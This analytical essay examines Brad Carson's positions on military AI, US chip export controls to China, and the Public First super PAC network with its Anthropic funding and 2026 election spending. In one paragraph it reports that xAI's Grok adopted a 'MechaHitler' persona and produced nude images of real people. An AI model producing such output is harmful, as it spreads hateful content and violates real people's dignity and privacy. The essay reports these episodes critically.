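Carson's view of military AI has shifted. In his May 2025 talk he asked whether AI would bring a revolution in military affairs and answered "not yet and maybe never". He recommended *The Masks of War*, by Carl Builder of RAND, for its idea that Americans like to replace soldiers with machines. He thought AI fitted that habit and called it "a bit of a fad". He said it could combine huge amounts of intelligence into one picture of the battlefield, but expected it to fail in the chaos of war, where events don't resemble its training data. He compared Ukraine's small attack drones to roadside bombs or a new form of artillery. He did not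 think war had been transformed even by Israel's Habsora system, which had enormously increased the number of targets Israeli forces could pick.

Ten months later he told Todd that AI was going to "transform military power". He didn't explain the change. He takes a middle position in *Sharing AI's Bounty*, a podcast interview, where he says that AI will shorten the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, but that war will remain a human activity. This position is the easiest to defend, because an army that strikes much faster can gain a decisive advantage even in a war that is otherwise quite familiar.

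Carson's experience at the Pentagon makes him worry more about the people who use the software. He told Todd that people too readily assume an answer on a screen is right because a computer produced it. If he is correct, a rule that a human must approve each strike offers less protection than it seems to, because the officer may approve whatever the system recommends, especially when it recommends hundreds of targets a day.

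That is also why Carson objects to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which he said was replacing Anthropic's Claude in much of the Defense Department's work. He called it the least reliable and least safeguarded of the leading models. His evidence was that Grok had adopted a "MechaHitler" persona and produced nude images of real people. Both episodes involved the public product, and he did not compare how the models perform on military tasks. But the episodes do show that xAI released Grok with poor controls, which is a fair reason for a military buyer to demand more testing.

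In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump urged closer work with AI companies that accept the Pentagon's demands and ordered a sweeping revision of Biden-era limits on military AI, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The memorandum largely shut out Anthropic but allowed a waiver for Claude Mythos, which the National Security Agency was using.

Carson told Todd that AI is "really the first kind of transformative military technology" to come from private companies. This is historically wrong. Hiram Maxim developed his machine gun privately in the 1880s, John Holland's company sold the US Navy its first commissioned submarine in 1900, and the Wright brothers had been flying for years before the Army bought one of their planes in 1909. The claim is more accurate for the period since 1940, when the government ran the atomic bomb project and paid for the early internet and satellite navigation, though a private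 laboratory invented the transistor in that period.

Carson is more convincing when he says that the government cannot see what the labs are doing. Army officers could watch the Wrights' machine fly and measure its speed before they paid for it. A model's abilities are much harder to observe, and a lab may use a new model internally for months before outsiders know it exists. Carson told Todd that the government had "no visibility" into this work, but that was an overstatement even then, because some labs were already submitting models for evaluation. By May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements with the Commerce Department on national security testing, though what officials see still depends largely on what the companies agree to show them.

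### How the chip controls work

Developers train a large AI model on thousands of specialised chips, then need many more to run it for users, which is called inference. The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to export chips above certain performance levels, and it can refuse licences for China. The aim is to leave Chinese labs short of computing power, or compute, so that they train fewer and weaker models and serve fewer users.

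Carson set out his reasoning in an October 2025 interview with Daniel Faggella, The Trajectory's *AGI Competition with Civility and Understanding*. ARI summarises one passage as saying that AI needs compute, data and energy, and that China leads in two of them while America still dominates compute. On this view, America would give up its one clear advantage by selling China its best chips. Faggella introduced Carson as someone who favours restraint over an all-out race, and Carson had said in May that most arms races in history were foolish and expensive. He had also complained that talk of a race with China was the strongest argument in Washington against regulating American labs. These views are in some tension with ARI's own case for chip controls, which rests on the same rivalry.

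The two positions can be compatible if the controls give the United States more time. A country that is comfortably ahead can test its models carefully, but it can also use its lead to go faster, and export rules don't require American labs to spend the extra time on safety.

### ARI's positions, from the diffusion rule to the H200

ARI's first large export campaign supported the AI diffusion rule, the Biden administration's plan to control the global spread of advanced chips. Before the rule came out, ARI asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to restrict chips and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of powerful closed models to allied countries. "We have to play hardball with our adversaries on AI," Carson said in MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework*. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had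 to comply.

By then ARI was campaigning against the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth. ARI asked for restrictions in April 2025, and the Commerce Department announced them the following week, though that is far too quick for the letter to have been the main cause. In July the administration changed its mind and let the sales resume. Carson and 19 others, among them former officials from both parties' administrations, objected in a *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025). They made several arguments:

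- The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's best chips for training but beats the restricted H100 at inference, which newer reasoning models need in large amounts.
- Chips for China use the same scarce memory and packaging plants as chips for American firms.
- Chinese companies share technology with the military, so a chip sold to a shopping site may end up helping an army.
- A reversal would make other countries doubt that the United States meant to keep its controls.

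The letter ended with the claim that the matter was "not a question of trade". But MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports* that ARI had told BIS in April that restricting the H20 would give the administration more leverage in its trade dispute with China. If an export control provides leverage, a president can reasonably trade it away, which is roughly what ARI later objected to.

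ARI supported the GAIN AI Act because of the argument about scarcity. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to countries of concern. Carson summarized the idea as "sell the chips to U.S. labs first." Microsoft's policy lead welcomed a revised draft. The Senate put the bill in its annual defence act in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version.

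On 29 October 2025 ARI sent the administration a memo against exporting Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest line. The immediate question was whether to export the B30A, a version for China with half the performance of the flagship B300 at half the price. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) explained that a buyer could therefore get the same computing power for the same money by ordering twice as many. ARI cited the institute's estimate that exports could cut America's lead over China in computing power from 31 times to less than four times, or even put China ahead. Within days Trump said on television that only the United States would have the most advanced chips, the result ARI and many others had argued for.

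The success was partial. On 8 December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, the generation before Blackwell, with the government taking a 25 percent cut. ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* cites the Institute for Progress as saying that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, while Blackwell chips are about 1.5 times faster than the H200 for training and five times faster for inference. In January 2026 BIS wrote the decision into a rule, ending the presumption that it would refuse a licence.

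ARI's case against selling China the H20 applies more strongly to the H200. But Carson told Roll Call in early 2026 that his test for candidates is whether they agree that America should not sell China "our best chips". The H200 isn't Nvidia's best chip, so a politician could pass that test and still accept H200 sales. This matters for the chip bills before Congress in 2026, because a ban on only Blackwell exports would meet Carson's test but fall short of the letter he signed.

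### How much a compute lead is worth

Opponents of strict controls argue that they backfire. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which earns money to improve its chips, while Nvidia loses a huge market and some of the income it spends on research. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* made the commercial argument against ARI's favoured bill and compared the bill to the diffusion rule. The administration used a similar argument for selling the H200. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), officials had concluded that Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance, so the sale carried less risk and American competition might hold Huawei back.

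The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. In its *H200 Letter to Lutnick* (2025), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited an analysis finding that critical parts of Huawei's flagship 910C chip had come from Taiwan and South Korea. A company that can design a good chip but needs foreign factories to make it is a much weaker rival than the chip's specifications suggest. Carson has heard experts say that China would need 15 or 20 years to reproduce the Western supply chain, including machines from ASML, Zeiss and Tokyo Electron, but he said he could not judge whether they were right.

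China's reaction to the H200 also complicates the case for selling it. Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that within a week David Sacks, who had backed the sales, said China was rejecting the chip in favour of its own. By mid-2026 Beijing had apparently still not approved purchases, according to The Blaze's *America's most powerful AI superchips may be in China's hands*. If Beijing will turn down better chips to protect its own industry, selling them won't keep China dependent on Nvidia. Years of American controls may have taught Beijing this caution. If so, critics of the controls were right about the cause, but lifting the controls came too late to help.

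ARI's point that chips are scarce is a good reply to the complaint about lost sales, at least for now. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that "everything's sold out", so a chip that doesn't go to China has another buyer. But Carson has bet a friend that America will not find enough electricity for its planned data centres, which he thought might need the output of 75 large nuclear reactors. If he is right, American firms will run short of power before they run short of chips, and keeping Nvidia's chips at home will help them less.

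Much of the disagreement is about how much a lead in compute matters, and how soon. If AI improves slowly, a lead of a few years may fade before it changes anything, but Nvidia will still have lost the market and Huawei will still be stronger. If AI improves quickly, those few years could matter more than anything that happens to Nvidia's sales. Recent evidence supports the faster scenario. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In November 2026 it reported that the length of task AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so critics who assume that progress has stalled are out of date.

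That supports ARI's case but doesn't settle it. METR measured what AI can do, but not how much of the improvement a rival loses with fewer chips, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek produced a breakthrough model in early 2025 despite the controls. A software advantage may also matter less on a battlefield. Carson said in his 2025 talk that China so dominates advanced manufacturing, especially robotics, that it would "almost certainly" be the first country to field robot soldiers, even if America always had the best model.

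## Election spending and ARI's independence

Carson believes lobbying money can stop a bill most voters want, and since 2025 he has been raising election money himself. He was responding to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Most of Leading the Future's money comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in OpenAI, chiefly the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) compares the network to Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 punishing candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked and rewarding allies in both parties.

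Leading the Future's directors, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, say they back candidates who want a national framework for AI that creates jobs and protects users. They present light regulation as crucial to the race with China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First a few months later as a counterweight. They wanted legislators who vote for AI rules to have some financial support. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quotes a statement from Carson that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards."

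### How Public First works

Public First Action, the central group, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit like ARI. It can run issue advertisements and fund super PACs without naming its donors. Three super PACs work alongside it. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in Molly White's tracker of technology money. The third, Public First, buys no advertising and passes its money to the other two. The split by party presumably helps in primaries, where open support from a Democratic group would do little for a Republican.

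Besides passing Carson's test on chip sales, candidates must support what he calls "reasonable guardrails" on AI. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First Action, it listed the priorities that the group's political allies should share:

- AI companies should have to show the public how they manage the risks of their most capable models.
- Congress should not override state AI laws unless it enacts stronger safeguards.
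- The government should control exports of AI chips.
- Regulation should first address the nearest serious dangers, which are biological weapons and cyberattacks that AI makes possible.

Carson, who has a super PAC of his own, told The Chuck Toddcast in March 2026 that super PACs were "destroying American democracy". He cited North Carolina's fourth congressional district, where he said each candidate had spent about $100,000 and super PACs had spent a couple of million dollars on each side. His own super PAC spent $1.6 million there supporting Representative Valerie Foushee. He said he would be "happy to stand down if everyone else would as well".

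This is the standard argument against disarming alone, and it has support, since Leading the Future came first and has raised more. But Carson risks little by making the offer, because by his own count four or five big networks would have to stop together. The argument also doesn't explain why Public First Action keeps its donors secret. He could publish their names and keep advertising, though some might then stop giving.

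### The money and Anthropic's gifts

Carson and Stewart originally hoped to raise $50 million. In March 2026 Carson put the figure for his super PACs at $75 million, which was probably a target or a total that included pledges. Public First Action announced on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, but $20 million of that had arrived in the previous ten days, so it had raised roughly $60 million by mid-June. The super PACs themselves had raised much less, about $30 million by 30 September, not counting transfers among the three, according to the federal filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million.

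Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on 12 February 2026. Its announcement mentioned public education but did not mention keeping the money out of elections. Reporters assumed the money would pay for campaigns, and Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* described it as support for a group backing congressional candidates. In April an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company disclosed this restriction only when asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

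The $20 million reported in July was Anthropic's second gift. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) described it as an addition to February's, and Anthropic's 21 July announcement put the total at $40 million. Three weeks earlier, a person familiar with the matter had told Axios that the company had given nothing since February. Anthropic says the group may not spend either gift on helping or opposing candidates at any level of government.

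Even with that restriction, the gifts can help Public First's election work. Under tax law, politics cannot be the main activity of a 501(c)(4), and lawyers usually take this to mean that political spending must stay below half of the group's total. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly as much of other donors' money on elections. The two kinds of spending are also hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer", which might not count as political activity because it asked viewers to call him, not to vote for him.

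### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had written an AI regulation bill, was seeking the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First backed him. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

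Carson's side spent more than Bores's opponents. Transformer's tracker puts Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending for Bores at $15.03 million, while Citation Needed puts it at $13.2 million. Subtracting each figure from Sledge's total leaves between $6 million and $8 million spent against Bores. Other groups were also involved, including DREAM NYC, a super PAC whose closeness to the Bores campaign led a government accountability group to raise concerns about illegal coordination.

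Public First found donors other than Anthropic and outspent its rival in the New York race. That disproved Transformer's suggestion in April that the group might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for elections. Public First still lost, but the result does not show that Leading the Future's money beat Bores, because primaries also depend on local loyalties, endorsements and what voters think of the other candidates.

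After losing, Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He had reason to look for some benefit in his defeat, but Sledge also thought the race might have pushed the industry out of public attention.

### The general election

Sledge calculated that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, mostly in safe seats, and had $34 million in hand according to its latest filings. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres and AI systems that "no one asked for".

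A simpler explanation for at least part of the drop is that a group that wants allies in both parties gets more for its money in safe-seat primaries, which decide who goes to Congress and draw fewer voters than general elections. Claypool's explanation better fits the large sum Leading the Future still had unspent a week before the vote.

The industry did badly in November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Leading the Future's side lost that race and that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs were defeated. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning. She also found that nearly three-quarters of the money had gone to competitive races, compared with Sledge's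 5 percent. But her figures combine crypto and AI money, and Sledge's stop before the last days of the campaign.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", a claim about its opponents that doesn't establish how its own candidates fared. Defending Our Values is also an AI super PAC, so some of the defeated Republicans may have been candidates it supported. Its candidates included Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Kevin Hern, who was running for the Senate in Oklahoma, where Carson lost a Senate race in 2004. Jobs and Democracy PAC supported Brian Poindexter, a House candidate in Ohio, and spent about $600,000 against the Republican congressman Gabe Evans.

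Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and the matching page for Jobs and Democracy PAC put the network's independent spending at about $26.4 million by the start of December. Of that, 57 percent supported Bores, who lost in June. The filings don't record election results, so they can't be used to calculate a win rate for November.

The effect of AI money is also hard to separate from everything else that moved voters in 2026. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, read the results as a rejection of President Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought anger about data centres had helped the Democrats. Both can be right, and in either case many Republicans with the industry's support would have lost even if Public First had spent nothing. A high win rate would also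 prove little, because a group can get one by backing candidates who are certain to win.

A super PAC may also have influence outside the races it enters. Spending records don't show whether a legislator dropped an AI bill for fear of Leading the Future or kept one because Public First promised to help. To measure this influence, a researcher would have to compare how similar legislators vote when they do and do not expect such spending. Bores's defeat could discourage legislators from writing AI bills, and the industry's losses in November could encourage them.

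### Who pays, and who is independent

Carson told Todd that ARI takes "no money from the tech sector at all" and named Coefficient Giving, Omidyar and the Packard Foundation among its biggest funders. When Todd pressed him, he added that some individual donors work for the labs, perhaps OpenAI or Anthropic. ARI's published policy is narrower and more accurate, since it rules out only corporate and foreign money. ARI also says it operates independently of its donors. Its partial list of supporters includes Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network and Carson, but not Packard.

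Roll Call reported that ARI's funders include philanthropies associated with founders of eBay and Facebook, so some of this money began as technology fortunes. It is still not corporate money, because a foundation has no product to sell. But outsiders cannot fully check whether ARI takes corporate money, because the law does not require it to publish its donors.

Carson runs both ARI and a network that, in his words, "kind of spun out of" it. The network's nonprofit has taken $40 million from Anthropic, and Carson admitted to Todd that there was "a bit of a tension". Citation Needed describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder and notes that critics suspect the company of pushing policies that would benefit its business. The suspicion is plausible because testing and reporting rules cost money, and a lab that already does much of this work would have less to change than its rivals. Chip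 controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Even if ARI itself takes no money from Anthropic, Carson has a reason to keep the company happy because it funds his network.

Carson replies that foundations and charities fund ARI, that the group often criticises technology companies, and that he and his colleagues had raised a lot of money for the network before they persuaded Anthropic to contribute. Anthropic adds that effective rules would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself.

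The dates support Carson's account of where his views came from. ARI was lobbying for chip controls and against preemption in 2025, well before Anthropic's first gift, so the company was funding positions he already held. Calling Anthropic the "chief funder" of the super PACs is also too strong, since their filings don't list the company as a donor. According to Transformer, its employees had given them about $3.4 million by the end of September, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. That is roughly a ninth of what the super PACs had raised. Anthropic provides a larger share of the nonprofit's money, with its two gifts making up as much as two-fifths of the funding known by late July.

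None of this removes the conflict of interest, which would affect how Carson treats Anthropic from now on. His complaint to Todd about Grok replacing Anthropic's Claude at the Pentagon came a month after the first gift. He had good reasons and had disclosed the connection earlier in the conversation, but he was still criticising a competitor of his network's largest known donor. However, the testing law he wants would bind Anthropic too. A public dispute between ARI and Anthropic over a rule that would cost the company money would be better evidence of independence.

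Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, published in April, made a separate complaint about secrecy. Transformer calculated that anonymous donors had sent at least $5.5 million to the super PACs through Public First Action, which lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future named all its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave Public First $500,000 openly, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, and its spokesperson accused opponents of regulation of trying to buy the election.

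Cohen is right that such arrangements are common in Washington, but the sums have grown. By the end of September, the nonprofit had transferred about $24 million to the super PACs, roughly four-fifths of all they had raised. Because Anthropic's terms exclude its own money, voters cannot tell who paid for most of the network's advertising.

Leading the Future is secretive about where its money goes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported in May that the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, had filed a complaint against two Leading the Future affiliates. The complaint alleges that each affiliate sent more than 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware corporations, which hid the firms that made the advertisements. That may well break disclosure rules, but it does not justify Public First Action's secrecy about its donors.

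Carson's own political plans could complicate his position further. When Roll Call asked in early 2026 whom he hoped would run for president in 2028, he answered, "A Democrat who can win," without naming anyone. His answer doesn't show that he intends to run for office himself, but if he sought federal office, he would have to give up control of the super PACs, since they may not coordinate their spending with a candidate.
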